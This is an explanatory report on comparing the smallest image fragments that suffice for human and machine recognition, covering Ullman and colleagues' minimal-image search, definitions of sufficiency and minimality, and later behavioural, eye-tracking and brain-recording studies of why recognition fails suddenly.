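# Comparing the smallest sufficient evidence for people and for models as a test of shared concepts

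## What the comparison tests

People can usually name an object from a small part of a photograph. A few spokes and a strip of tyre are enough for "bicycle", and in an example from the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Less than Meets the Eye*, a curved handle is enough for "cup". Image-labelling programs will also often return the same label after an experimenter blanks out most of a picture. Since 2016, researchers in vision and machine learning have compared the two abilities. They search for the smallest pieces of an image that suffice for people and for a model, then test whether the model's pieces also suffice for people. The comparison rests on the claim that a model that has learned anything like the human concept of a bicycle should need roughly the same evidence as a person to recognise one.

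Comparing accuracy does not settle that claim. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a neural network to tell pictures containing a closed outline from pictures whose outline stayed open. On new pictures of the same kind the network was right 99.95% of the time, and people about 88% of the time. With white lines in place of black ones people still scored about 91%, while changes to the colour or width of the lines took the network down to roughly chance. Anyone who had inferred from the high scores that the network had the concept of a closed outline would have been too quick. Fragments allow a finer comparison, because the experimenter controls exactly what evidence each side receives. (A fragment is any part of an input, such as a crop, a set of pixels, some frames or some words, shown with the rest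 removed.)

The idea predates the networks. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a method that covers a picture with a mask of randomly placed, soft-edged holes and records which holes lead people to the right answer. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) applied the method to faces, testing both people and a simple picture-matching program, and found that the two relied on only partly the same regions. The present form of the comparison dates from *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016), which searched for crops that people can only just name and then gave those crops to computer models.

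### Sufficient for a model, sufficient for people

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. It computes a confidence score for each category, usually a number between 0 and 1 used as an estimated probability, and chooses the category with the highest score. Most classifiers in these experiments are neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights on labelled examples. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and its later layers to combinations of them. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of fixed size, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information from all the patches at every layer. A vision-language model takes an image and a question in words and answers in words.

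Write x for the whole input and S for the part that stays. Then x_S is the version of x in which some stand-in, such as grey, zero or the average value in the data, replaces everything outside S. This replacement is called masking. Write f for the model's confidence score in the category of interest. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, count S as sufficient when

f(x_S) ≥ τ

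where τ is a threshold that the experimenter fixes beforehand. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph at 0.98 for "bicycle" and τ is 0.9. If the score is still 0.93 when only a patch of the front wheel remains on a grey ground, the patch is sufficient. Had the experimenter set τ at 0.95, it would not be.

Other papers define the "same decision" differently. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, require only that the top category stay the same, and they acknowledge that the model's confidence can then be very low. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same rule. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use a much stricter definition with no stand-in. They call S sufficient if the answer stays the same whatever values the rest of the input takes. The wheel patch would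 probably fail that test, since an experimenter could surround it with a photograph of a dog. They also give a softer version, in which the answer must stay the same with at least a chosen probability when the rest of the input comes from a specified distribution. Fragments found using a stand-in are therefore sufficient against that background, and another background might give different ones.

The comparison first requires checking whether the model gives the same answer when the whole input is removed. If it does, the answer cannot be attributed to any fragment, and the procedure of Carter and colleagues returns none. The check matters in practice for vision-language models. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers as though it had an image when it received only the question.

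For people, the counterpart of the confidence score is the recognition rate, the share of observers who correctly name a fragment shown alone. A fragment is sufficient for people if that share is at least 50%. Ullman and colleagues say on the project's web page that their results do not depend much on the exact threshold. A 50% threshold suits a task in which people have to come up with a name, but if they had only two names to choose from, they could reach it by guessing.

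The two definitions measure different things. A recognition rate of 0.6 means that six in ten people named the fragment, however sure each of them felt. A confidence score of 0.6 is how confident a single model is in its label. A study that compares the two is therefore comparing different quantities on the same scale. A closer equivalent to the human rate would be the share of correct labels among many networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts.

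### Necessary, and minimal

A fragment can be sufficient without being necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as necessary when removing it returns the model's output to its baseline, the average output when the model has no information about the particular input. The front wheel of the bicycle may well be sufficient but not necessary, because the back wheel would also be sufficient.

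*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a basket of strawberries. Every strawberry influences the score, so a method that measures influence highlights them all. A search for the smallest sufficient set picks out one strawberry or a few and ignores the rest, because one is already enough. Such a search finds only one sufficient set, and there may be others. Carter and colleagues therefore repeat it. They find a sufficient fragment, mask it and search what remains, stopping once the remainder no longer reaches the threshold. In one beer review that a model rated as positive about aroma, they found three separate sets of words, each enough on its own.

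Bassan and colleagues distinguish two senses of "minimal." A subset-minimal set stops being sufficient if any part is removed, while a cardinally minimal set has the fewest parts of any sufficient set. In their example, a rule with three yes-or-no inputs gives "yes" if x1 is true, or if x2 and x3 are both true. When all three are true, x1 alone is sufficient, and so are x2 and x3 together. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the set containing x1 is cardinally minimal.

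Published fragments are rarely minimal in the stronger sense. Kelly and colleagues describe theirs as approximately minimal and not necessarily the minimum. Carter and colleagues prove only that masking any one further feature makes their sets insufficient. Masking two together might still leave a sufficient set, because a model's score can fall and then rise again as more features are masked. In the human experiments, "minimal" is relative to the reductions the experimenters tried. A minimal image, or minimal recognizable configuration (MIRC), is a crop that at least half of observers can name, but whose five slightly smaller or blurrier versions, called sub-minimal images, all fall below that rate.

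Bassan and colleagues use majority rules to show that the number of subset-minimal sets, which are smallest only in the weaker sense, can grow exponentially with the number of features. If a rule gives "yes" when most of its 21 inputs are true, and all 21 are true, then any 11 of them form a subset-minimal sufficient set. There are 352,716 such sets, and two of them can share as few as one input. Two searches on the same rule could therefore return almost entirely different fragments, so poor overlap between a human fragment and a model's is, by itself, weak evidence that people and the model follow different rules.

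### Sharpness, location and exchange

The comparison breaks up into three questions.

One test is whether recognition drops as sharply in models as in people. The usual measure is the recognition gap, which is the fall in people's recognition rate, or in a model's score, from a minimal fragment to its reduced version. If 90% of observers name a crop and 20% name the version with a little more trimmed off, the gap is 0.7. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found sharp drops in networks as well as in people. The gap measures how abruptly recognition fails, but not what the fragment contained.

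The Dice coefficient measures how much two fragments overlap. It is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Kelly and colleagues use it to compare models with one another. On a photograph of a seashell, most models' fragments clustered around the upper part of the shell, but one convolutional network's fragment lay elsewhere and had a coefficient of 0 with another model's.

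An exchange test checks whether people and a model can recognise each other's fragments. It shows people the fragments that suffice for the model, and gives the model the fragments that suffice for people. The test may well succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Good agreement on location does not guarantee success, because a model's fragment can be a scatter of separate pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that confidently label small photographs from 5% of the pixels, in which people can make out nothing meaningful. If people need a crop of a wheel, for example, the model's pixels could all lie inside that crop and still look like specks to them.

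When Funke and colleagues ran a search modelled on the human experiment on a network, the network's score fell about as suddenly as human recognition does, but its minimal fragments differed from the human ones. A researcher who compared only the drops would conclude that the network matched people.

### From the same evidence to the same concept

This report uses a modest sense of "concept". A system has the concept of a bicycle if it can pick out new bicycles when irrelevant details change, and if its answer depends on the parts of a bicycle and how they fit together. The network that failed when the outlines changed colour had not shown that it had the concept of a closed outline. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) reports that people consistently identify several components even in minimal images, which are very small crops.

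A cue is whatever in the fragment prompts the answer. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* gives the example of a hammer, whose metal head alone should cue the concept "hammer" much more readily than a plain wooden handle would.

With these terms, the argument from matching fragments to shared concepts runs as follows.

1. The smallest sufficient fragments for people and for the model lie in the same places, and each side can recognise the other's. Experiments can measure this.
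2. People and the model respond to the same cue inside those fragments. This is an assumption.
3. The same cue also produces the answer when the whole object is in view. This is an assumption too.
4. The cue leads to the same concept in both. This is a further assumption, and the largest.

The move to step 2 can fail because even a tiny crop contains several possible cues. A patch of wheel has spokes, a curved rim, the texture of rubber and perhaps some road. The same patch could be sufficient for both a person who goes by the arrangement of the spokes and a network that goes by the texture.

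The method itself creates a difficulty for step 3. Ullman and colleagues use minimal images because a whole object is redundant. Removing one feature from it hardly affects recognition, whereas every feature in a minimal image matters. Because of that redundancy, a cue that is indispensable in the fragment may contribute little to recognition in an ordinary photograph. Models have a further problem, since a mostly masked picture is unlike anything in their training data, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge of practically every masked image their method generates.

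As for step 4, Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) tested pigeons with the Bubbles method and found that the birds used some of the same features as people in a companion study. Few would conclude that pigeons share the human concepts involved. Bonnar and colleagues, writing only about people, called the relationship between behaviour and mental representations "tenuous".

Researchers nonetheless make the same inference when they compare people. Ullman and colleagues note that recognition fails at the same images for different observers, and suggest that the observers therefore have similar visual representations. In the Weizmann Institute of Science article, Ullman went further and took the common breaking point as a hint that object recognition is "hardwired". For two people, the inference also has support from outside the experiment, because they have the same kind of eyes and brain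 and have handled many of the same objects. A network shares none of this with a person, so comparing the two relies more heavily on the assumptions.

Inferring different concepts from a mismatch is no safer. In the basket of strawberries, a search might select a berry on the left for the model and one on the right for people, although both the model and people would recognise either berry. A failed exchange, in which one side doesn't recognise the berry selected for the other, is stronger evidence of a difference because both sides are judging the same berry.

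## Finding the smallest images that people recognise

To find the smallest images that people can name, Ullman and colleagues cut down whole pictures until people could no longer recognise them. The ten greyscale pictures they used showed a bicycle, a car, a horse, a ship, an eye, a suit, a pair of glasses, an aeroplane, an eagle and a fly. Several later studies of minimal images reuse crops from these pictures, so they share the strengths and weaknesses of the original search.

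### Cutting a picture down

Each picture started at 50 × 50 image samples. The number of samples limits how much detail an image can hold, whatever its size on a screen. By Shannon's sampling theorem, each pair of light and dark stripes needs at least two samples across it, so a picture 50 samples wide can show at most 25 pairs. Ullman and colleagues enlarged every image to 100 × 100 pixels by interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between the samples and adds no information. An image 15 samples wide therefore looked as large as one 40 samples wide, but blurrier.

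People can recognise a whole object from a coarse image with 50 samples a side. In *What Takes the Brain so Long*, Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020) showed students the ten full pictures at this resolution, and the students named all of them when they had unlimited time. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman likewise report in *Tiny images* that people recognise scenes about as well from 32 × 32 pixel colour images as from full-size photographs.

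From there the search went as follows, where a "patch" is the picture or any part of it, at any resolution.

1. Show the patch to a group of observers and ask each of them to name the object.
2. If at least half succeed, make five reduced versions. Four are crops that keep 80% of the width and height, one from each corner. The fifth keeps the whole view but has 20% fewer samples along each side.
3. Show each reduced version to new observers, and go back to step 2 with every version that at least half of them can name.
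4. If none of the five reaches half, record the patch as a minimal image.

The side of a patch therefore shrinks from 50 samples to 40, then 32, then about 26, 20, 16 and 13. At each step all five versions have the same number of samples, but the four crops show a smaller area at the same sharpness, while the fifth version shows the same area less sharply. As a result, the search can end with quite different kinds of image. In a 2015 summer-school lecture, Ullman showed that some minimal images of the eagle were blurred views of almost the whole bird, while others covered only a small area around the head and eye.

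Ullman and colleagues also assumed that if people can recognise a patch, they can recognise the larger versions it came from. This would mean that if people can't recognise a patch, they can't recognise anything cut from it, so the search can skip those patches. A complete tree six steps deep would contain 19,531 patches for each picture, although many would be nearly identical. The experiment tested 3,553 across all ten pictures.

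The assumption is plausible. When Benoni and colleagues tested ten minimal images and the slightly larger patches they came from, people named 69% of the minimal images and 93% of the larger patches. The assumption could still fail in some cases, for instance if a larger crop included misleading background. The search would then miss any minimal image further down that branch. The minimal images it did find would be unaffected, because at least half of the observers had named them.

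### What the search found

Ullman and colleagues recruited 14,008 observers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They showed each observer one patch from each picture and collected about 24 valid answers per patch.

Each picture yielded an average of 15.1 minimal images. Ullman's slides, *Minimal Images Class*, give 16.9; the published figure leaves out images that overlap heavily with others. The average minimal image was 14.9 samples on a side. A square of that size holds about 220 samples, roughly 9% of the 2,500 in the starting picture. For comparison, Ullman put the fovea, the small central area of the retina with the sharpest vision, at about 250 × 250 samples.

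A picture has about fifteen minimal images, many of them partly overlapping, so hiding one usually leaves others in view. A researcher testing whether a model's fragment matches a human one should therefore compare it with all the picture's minimal images.

Ullman and colleagues also measured how far the recognition rate fell from each minimal image to each of its five reduced versions. The largest fall for each image was 0.57 on average. The procedure does not guarantee a fall this large, since a patch that 52% of people name would count as minimal even if 48% could name each of its reduced versions. Some falls were much larger than the average. In the lecture, Ullman showed a patch of the horse that 93% of 30 people had named, beside a very similar reduced version that only 3% had named. In another pair, recognition of the ship fell from about 80% to zero when the crop cut off a pointed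 tip.

The 0.57 figure is the average of the steepest falls, so a typical reduction lowers recognition by less. Picking the largest of five differences, each based on a couple of dozen answers, also inflates the figure slightly. Another figure, 0.71, is the human gap on the crops that Ullman and colleagues used to compare people with models, but Holzinger, Ullman and colleagues (2019), in *Minimal Recognizable Configurations Elicit Category-selective Responses in Higher Order Visual Cortex*, quote it as the average drop for minimal images in general.

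The change that destroys recognition, which the original paper's abstract calls "minute", often looks small but is larger when measured in samples. A patch that loses 20% of both its width and its height loses 36% of its samples. For example, going from 15 samples a side to 12 reduces the total from 225 to 144. People are certainly sensitive to which details are lost, as the ship shows, but any account of recognition could allow for a fairly steep fall in recognition when more than a third of the samples are removed.

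### One look per person, and as long as they liked

Someone who has just seen a horse in one patch will also see it in a reduced version, such as a blurrier crop, that would otherwise have meant nothing to them. Ullman and colleagues therefore never showed anyone two patches from the same picture. In a later study, Holzinger and colleagues showed the minimal and reduced versions of each object to different people. Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, showed everyone both versions but calculated recognition rates only from the version each person saw first.

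The experiment needed many people because each person could give only one answer per picture. With about 355 patches per picture and 24 answers per patch, the search would have needed at least 8,500 people even if every answer had been usable.

Observers could look at a patch for as long as they liked. Benoni and colleagues later showed how much depends on this. In some of their conditions a patch appeared briefly and a scrambled version of it, called a mask, followed at once to interrupt further processing. With 200 milliseconds of viewing before the mask, people named 18% of the minimal images. The rate rose to 45% at 500 milliseconds, 50% at one second and 60% at two, and without any limit it reached 69%. Their results for larger images make the consequence for the search clear:

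| Viewing time | Minimal image | Slightly larger patch | Whole object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms, then a mask | 18% | 34% | 99% |
| No limit | 69% | 93% | 100% |

If Ullman and colleagues had shown their patches for only a fifth of a second, even the slightly larger ones would have failed the 50% test, and the search would have ended at bigger images. Recognition also depends on eye movements. Gruber and colleagues ran two pilot tests, with five people in each, in which participants could not scan the image. One group had to stare at a central cross, and for the other the image moved with the eye. Recognition was around 30% in both, against 80% for people who could look around freely. A minimal image is therefore the smallest that suffices for someone who has time to look around it. Allowing free viewing makes sense if the aim is to find what information people need, because a time limit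 would also test how quickly they can use it.

### Naming without a list

The observers had no list of answers to choose from, which made lucky guesses unlikely and avoided hinting at the answer. Someone who knows that the image must show a horse or a ship can identify it from much less evidence than someone who has no idea what it shows.

Two of the later studies asked mainly whether people had recognised the image. Holzinger and colleagues could not collect spoken answers from participants in a brain scanner, so participants pressed one key for "recognised" and another for "not recognised". Gruber and colleagues had participants answer yes or no by moving their eyes, then asked them to name the objects after the session. Such answers depend on how sure a person wants to be before saying yes, and a confident mistake would count as a success. Some evidence suggests that this problem is modest.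 None of Gruber and colleagues' participants gave a false name afterwards, and in the experiment of Benoni and colleagues, people's average confidence was 4.97 out of 7 when they were right and 2.82 when they gave a wrong name.

When people name images freely, it is hard to decide which answers to count as correct. Ullman and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds, and accepted answers close to the right one, such as "cow" for a horse. Benoni and colleagues used a version of this rule that accepted a word if it shared a direct parent with the correct word or a common ancestor two levels up, so "bee" was right for the fly but "spider" was wrong. They also accepted the name of a visible part, such as "wheel" for the bicycle or "tie" for the suit.

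Without some such allowance, the experiment would have tested vocabulary as well as vision. Most people would agree that someone who sees a bee in a blurred image of a fly has seen something. But the allowance also changes what observers have to recognise in a minimal image. A patch that half of the observers call "horse" or "cow" may contain enough detail to show a large four-legged animal but not enough to tell which. If a classifier has separate categories for horses and cows, and the researcher marks "cow" as an error for the classifier but not for people, the people have an easier task. The researcher can meaningfully compare their recognition rates only if the same scoring rule applies to both.

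### How well the rates hold up

Ullman and colleagues checked the reliability of their recognition rates by splitting the answers into two halves and comparing the rates from each, which correlated at 0.91. They also repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory, where the rates correlated at 0.84 with those from the website. Changing the display size from 1 to 4 degrees of visual angle, roughly one to four centimetres seen from 57 centimetres away, had no effect. This is reassuring for an online study, because the experimenters cannot control how far people sit from their screens.

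A correlation, however, shows only that the same patches tend to be easy or hard in both settings. It would be just as high if everyone in the laboratory did worse by the same amount, but that drop could push some patches below a fixed threshold of 50%. Benoni and colleagues compared the recognition rates directly. Their ten minimal images had an average rate of 80% online and 69% in the laboratory, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For the slightly larger patches, the rates were 95% and 93%. They mention that online participants may tend to score higher, but also note that the fixed display size in the laboratory may not have been ideal for these images.

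Such a shift can change whether an image counts as minimal if its recognition rate is close to 50%. In the laboratory, with no time limit, 91% of people named the glasses and 86% the eye, but only 54% named the ship, 51% the horse and 46% the suit. The suit would no longer count as a minimal image under the 50% rule. However, 16 of the 35 people in that condition named it, so two more correct answers would have put it back above the threshold.

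Later studies give better support for the drop itself. Gruber and colleagues tested 20 people in a laboratory, giving them three seconds to look at each image. On first viewing, people recognised 80% of the minimal images and 24% of the reduced versions, and recognition fell by more than 50 percentage points for nine of the ten objects. The researchers had chosen pairs with a large gap in the original data, so their result confirms that steep falls occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Holzinger and colleagues also found a clear difference when they tested 18 people on the objects and on new crops of faces and places.

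Holzinger and colleagues compared their minimal images with the reduced versions on five basic measures, including contrast, homogeneity and entropy (how varied the brightness values are), and found no significant differences. These overall statistics therefore do not seem to explain why people find the reduced versions harder to recognise.

### What ten grey pictures leave out

The original search used one picture from each of ten classes, so some of its minimal images might depend more on the particular photograph than on what horses or ships generally look like. Ullman and colleagues partly addressed this when they prepared material for testing models. They collected matching crops from other pictures, such as the tails of other aeroplanes, and tested them on people as well. Ullman reports that 60 of these crops were also minimal images, which suggests that at least some minimal images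 are of a kind that recurs across photographs.

Later work has covered more kinds of images. Holzinger and colleagues used new crops from the same kind of search, run on images of mouths, noses, whole faces, houses, landscapes and cityscapes. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a related search with over 3,000 people and 36 first-person videos of kitchen tasks. The searches still cover only a small share of the thousands of categories that people can name.

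More pictures would do less to make up for the lack of colour and fine detail. Colour can be a strong cue, and a search on grey images cannot find a fragment that depends on it. At 50 samples across a whole eagle, most of the feather texture is probably lost before the first crop. Many people might recognise a bird from a small, sharp patch of plumage, but this search could not have produced such a patch. Its results therefore favour outlines and the arrangement of parts. If a model then turned out to rely on texture where people appeared to rely on shape, some of the contrast could come from the experimenters' choice of images to show people.

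The search also considered only square crops. It could not keep the two wheels of a bicycle and discard the frame, or keep the outline of a ship and blank out the inside. Procedures for models often remove pixels one by one or in small groups and can leave pieces scattered over the picture. Human and model fragments may then differ in shape because the two searches allowed different shapes, regardless of what people and models would have recognised. A corner crop also trims two sides at once, so when recognition fails, the experimenter cannot tell which side held the important detail. In the lecture, Ullman described following up one minimal image by trimming only its left side or only its bottom edge, which helps locate the detail but requires a new group of observers for each version.

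Finally, recognition rates describe groups. Nobody saw two patches from the same picture, so the experiment never measured where recognition failed for any one person. A rate of 50% could mean that half of the population can always name the patch and the other half never can, or that each person has an even chance on a given occasion. This ambiguity hardly matters when the rate falls very steeply, as with the horse. If 28 people out of 30 name one version and one out of 30 names the next, recognition must fail between those two versions for nearly everyone. The ambiguity matters a good deal when the rate slips from 55% to 35%, because some people would stop recognising the object at that step, while others would have stopped earlier or could still name it after a further cut. A model with a single confidence score has one breaking point on each picture, but for images like these people may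 not share a single breaking point to compare with it.

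## Why human recognition fails so suddenly

Ullman and colleagues attributed the steep falls in recognition to particular details in the minimal image that the sub-minimal image lacks. Later experiments highlighted the time people need to work out what a minimal image shows and the small eye movements they make while looking at it.

The cause of this sudden drop in recognition affects what a comparison with models can show. People may fail because the crop no longer shows how a horse's head fits together, in which case the drop reflects something they know about horses. But if they fail because human eyes cannot extract enough from a tiny, blurred picture, there is no reason to expect the same drop in a network that receives every pixel at once.

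### A missing part or relation

People see a lot of structure in minimal images. In *Full interpretation of minimal images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) asked online observers to label what they saw. The observers consistently labelled an average of eight parts per image. In a crop of a man's collar and tie, these included the knot, both edges of the tie and the line where the suit meets the shirt.

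Ben-Yosef and colleagues then wrote a program, which they call an interpretation model, to find the same parts. It starts with a crop and a proposed label, such as "horse's head", and proceeds in four steps.

1. It detects points, edges and small regions that could be parts of the object.
2. It tries out different ways of matching these candidates to the parts it expects, such as the ear, the mane and the lower edge of the head.
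3. For each way of matching them, it measures properties and relations, for example whether an edge is straight, whether two edges join, or whether one ends inside a region.
4. A classifier trained on labelled examples scores how well the measurements fit a horse's head, and the program keeps the match with the highest score.

In symbols, the score of a crop I is

max over π of g(φ(I, π))

where π is one way of matching candidates to parts, φ is the list of measurements and g is the classifier. If even the best score is low, nothing in the crop is arranged like a horse's head, and the program rejects the label.

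The researchers chose many of the relations by comparing minimal images with their sub-minimal versions. In one pair, two edges of the horse's muzzle joined in the minimal image but not in the sub-minimal one. They tested a relation further if it also distinguished at least three other pairs, and kept it if it improved the classifier's average precision by at least 1%. Other relations came from pictures that a neural network mistook for the object but people did not. The final list has 14 entries. Three of them, which cover the location and appearance of parts, were already common in earlier models.

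The researchers tested how well the program located the parts by comparing its labels with a person's. They divided the area where the two sets of labels overlap by the total area they cover, and adapted this measure for edges and points. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Crop | Program with the 3 common relations | Program with all 14 | A second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
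| Man in a suit | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Bicycle | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The additional relations clearly helped, though the program still agreed with the first person less well than a second person did.

The program came much closer to matching the sharp drop in human recognition. Ben-Yosef and colleagues collected 12 new minimal and 20 new sub-minimal images each of horses' heads and men in suits. From minimal to sub-minimal images, human recognition fell by 0.75 for the horses and 0.74 for the suits. The share of images that the program accepted fell by 0.75 and 0.76, while the share accepted by a conventional network trained on similar examples fell much less.

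This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had chosen the relations because they separated minimal from sub-minimal images, so the test mainly shows that those relations carry over to new photographs of the same two subjects. The program also had an easier task, since it had to decide whether a crop showed a horse's head, while people had to name the horse without prompting.

Another experiment avoids both problems because it tested only people. Ben-Yosef and colleagues redrew minimal images as sketches or simple cartoons that people could still recognise, then altered one relation and left the rest of the drawing nearly unchanged. Removing a sharp bend from the outline of a tie cut recognition from 57% to 14%. Shading two matching regions differently lowered recognition from 91% to 23%. In two other cases, they kept the original image and recoloured at most four pixels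 to match their neighbours, and recognition fell from 67% to 32% and from 58% to 19%.

The four-pixel edits are the best evidence that specific details matter. A standard reduction removes more than a third of a crop's samples, whereas four pixels make up less than 2% of even a 15 × 15 image. But these are the published examples, and they don't show how often such a small edit would have so large an effect.

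The same approach works for more than single objects. *A model for interpreting social interactions in local image regions* (2017) reports large drops in recognition for small crops of people interacting. It uses pairs of minimal and sub-minimal images to find the body parts and relations that observers need to recognize the interaction.

### Time to check a guess

It is still unclear why losing one detail makes people so much less likely to recognize an object. If they simply added up the evidence from eight parts, removing one would usually make them a little less likely to name the object.

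Ullman and colleagues suggest that recognition has two stages. A quick first pass through the visual system produces a few possible objects. The system then returns to the image to check for the parts and relations that each object should have. Researchers call this second stage top-down processing because it runs from an idea of the object back to the details. If this check failed, the observer would have no answer, which could explain why losing a single relation is so damaging.

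A checking stage should take time, and people do take a long time to recognise minimal images. Benoni and colleagues found that nobody could name them after 50 milliseconds of viewing followed by a scrambled mask, and only 3% could after 100 milliseconds. Even with no time limit, students named minimal images only about as often as whole objects shown for 50 milliseconds before a mask (73%). Recognition varied widely across the ten images. After 200 milliseconds of viewing without a mask, 94% of students could name the car, but only 16% could name the ship.

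When the image appeared for 200 milliseconds, leaving out the mask raised recognition from 18% to 45%, the same rate as for 500 milliseconds with a mask. The image was on the screen for 200 milliseconds with or without the mask, so the improvement must have come from processing that continued after it disappeared.

Benoni and colleagues take the slow recognition as a sign of top-down checking, but they did not test that explanation directly. People may instead gather evidence gradually until they have enough to decide. The researchers consider this a poor fit because the picture does not change while people look at it, and because standard models of the process cover a choice between two answers, whereas people naming an object have thousands. But a still picture can also provide evidence gradually. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) points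 out that different kinds of visual information, such as coarse and fine detail, may reach the brain's visual areas at different times. A gradual build-up could also produce a steep drop in recognition if a sub-minimal image always left people just short of the evidence they needed.

Slow recognition is also common with other degraded pictures. Murata, Hamada and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic Process Underlying Emergent Recognition of Visual Objects Hidden in Degraded Images*, studied photographs reduced to pure black and white, which people often recognise suddenly after seconds or tens of seconds. Across seven experiments, *Object Recognition's Garden Path* found that blurring a picture delayed recognition, while breaking it into fragments did not. The proposed reason is that people first organise a blurred picture wrongly, and this first impression then shapes what they see. Minimal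 images are usually cropped and blurred, so some of the delay in recognising them could come from recovering from a wrong first impression.

Benoni and colleagues found that people need time to recognise a minimal image. They tested minimal images, slightly larger crops and whole objects, but no sub-minimal images, so their results do not show whether people fail on sub-minimal images because a check fails.

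### Eye movements

People's eyes jump from one point to another several times a second and drift slightly between jumps. Many cells in the retina respond mainly to changes in brightness, so the signal that reaches the brain depends on both the edges in an image and how the eye moves across them.

Gruber and colleagues investigated whether eye movements could help explain who recognises what. They tracked people's eyes during each three-second viewing of a minimal or sub-minimal image, and compared the 251 viewings that ended in recognition with the 149 that did not. The eyes made jumps at about the same rate in both cases, but drifted faster between jumps when people failed to recognise the object.

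The researchers then moved a simulated retina of 400 × 400 cells over each image along the path the person's eyes had taken. They trained a classifier to tell from the simulated activity whether the person had recognised the object. Using activity from the fourth pause between eye jumps, about two and a half seconds into the viewing, the classifier was right 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did no better than chance when given only the speed of the eyes, or when the researchers combined the eye movements from one viewing with the image from another, so the useful information depended on the combination of the particular eye movements and the particular image.

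On this account, people may fail to recognise a sub-minimal image because their eye movements over it produce a less informative signal. That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The 81% is the best result from several pauses, and another way of summarising the same activity reached only 61%. Familiarity with the object may also have affected the comparison, because the published rates imply that in about 147 of the 251 successful viewings, the person had already seen another version of the image.

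Causation could also run the other way. Many people had probably recognised the object by the fourth pause, and recognition may have changed how their eyes moved. Gruber and colleagues note that eyes tend to drift faster when viewing conditions are difficult.

A direct test is to stop people from scanning the image. In two small pilot groups tested this way, recognition of minimal images was only about 30%. Benoni and colleagues also told their students to keep looking at a central mark, but 60% of them recognised the minimal images after two seconds, even with a mask. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Benoni and colleagues do not mention an eye tracker, so their students may have looked around despite the instruction. Neither pilot group saw whole objects, so it is unclear whether the restriction also made ordinary pictures harder to recognise.

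The pilot experiments also did not include sub-minimal images. Their recognition rate for minimal images was close to the 24% that people achieved on sub-minimal images when they could look freely. The drop would almost disappear if recognition of sub-minimal images stayed near 24% without scanning, but much of it would remain if that rate fell to nearly zero. Testing both kinds of image without scanning, with enough people, would do more to settle the role of eye movements than another classifier would.

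### Recordings from the brain

Brain imaging can help show where the brain responds differently to minimal and sub-minimal images. Holzinger and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while people viewed crops of faces, objects and places. Areas known to respond strongly to one of these categories, such as faces, were more active for minimal images of that category, which are still recognisable, than for sub-minimal ones.

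In most of these areas, sub-minimal images of the preferred category also produced more activity than scrambled pictures. Some information about the category therefore seems to reach these areas even when people cannot name what they see. This fits a first guess that later fails a check, but it fits a gradual build-up of evidence equally well, because a weaker image would then produce a weaker response.

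In the early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges, neither minimal nor sub-minimal images produced reliably different activity from scrambled ones. However, minimal images of objects produced somewhat more activity there than sub-minimal ones, which Holzinger and colleagues attributed to low-level features. They also tested whether people with a larger difference in brain activity showed a larger difference in recognition, and found this link in three areas for faces but in none for objects or places. Functional MRI is too slow to show whether the extra activity leads to recognition or follows from it.

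Casile, Cordier and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, recorded from 12 epilepsy patients through electrodes that doctors had implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Such electrodes can track brain activity to within milliseconds. Six patients had enough responsive electrodes to compare the frontal lobe, behind the forehead, with the temporal lobe, which contains areas involved in recognising objects. When these patients saw minimal images, the frontal lobe's influence on the temporal lobe was stronger at first, typically from about 96 milliseconds, and the reverse influence became stronger later, from about 312 milliseconds. With sub-minimal images, the researchers found only the temporal lobe's influence on the frontal lobe.

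This pattern fits the idea that the frontal lobe sends a guess back for checking, but the experiment's design allows a simpler explanation. Patients saw each minimal image ten times, in blocks that normally contained only two kinds of object. After the first showing or two, they probably knew which objects to expect, and the early frontal signal could reflect that expectation. The timing makes this more likely, because 96 milliseconds is about as early as researchers usually detect any information in the brain about an object's identity.

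The study also gives evidence on whether individuals have a sharp breaking point, which the original experiment could not show. In the same patients, recognition fell by 87 percentage points from minimal to sub-minimal images. Part of that drop comes from the method, because Casile and colleagues classified images as minimal or sub-minimal by each patient's own answers and left out objects for which they found no such break. Someone who recognises an image once will also tend to recognise it on every later showing.

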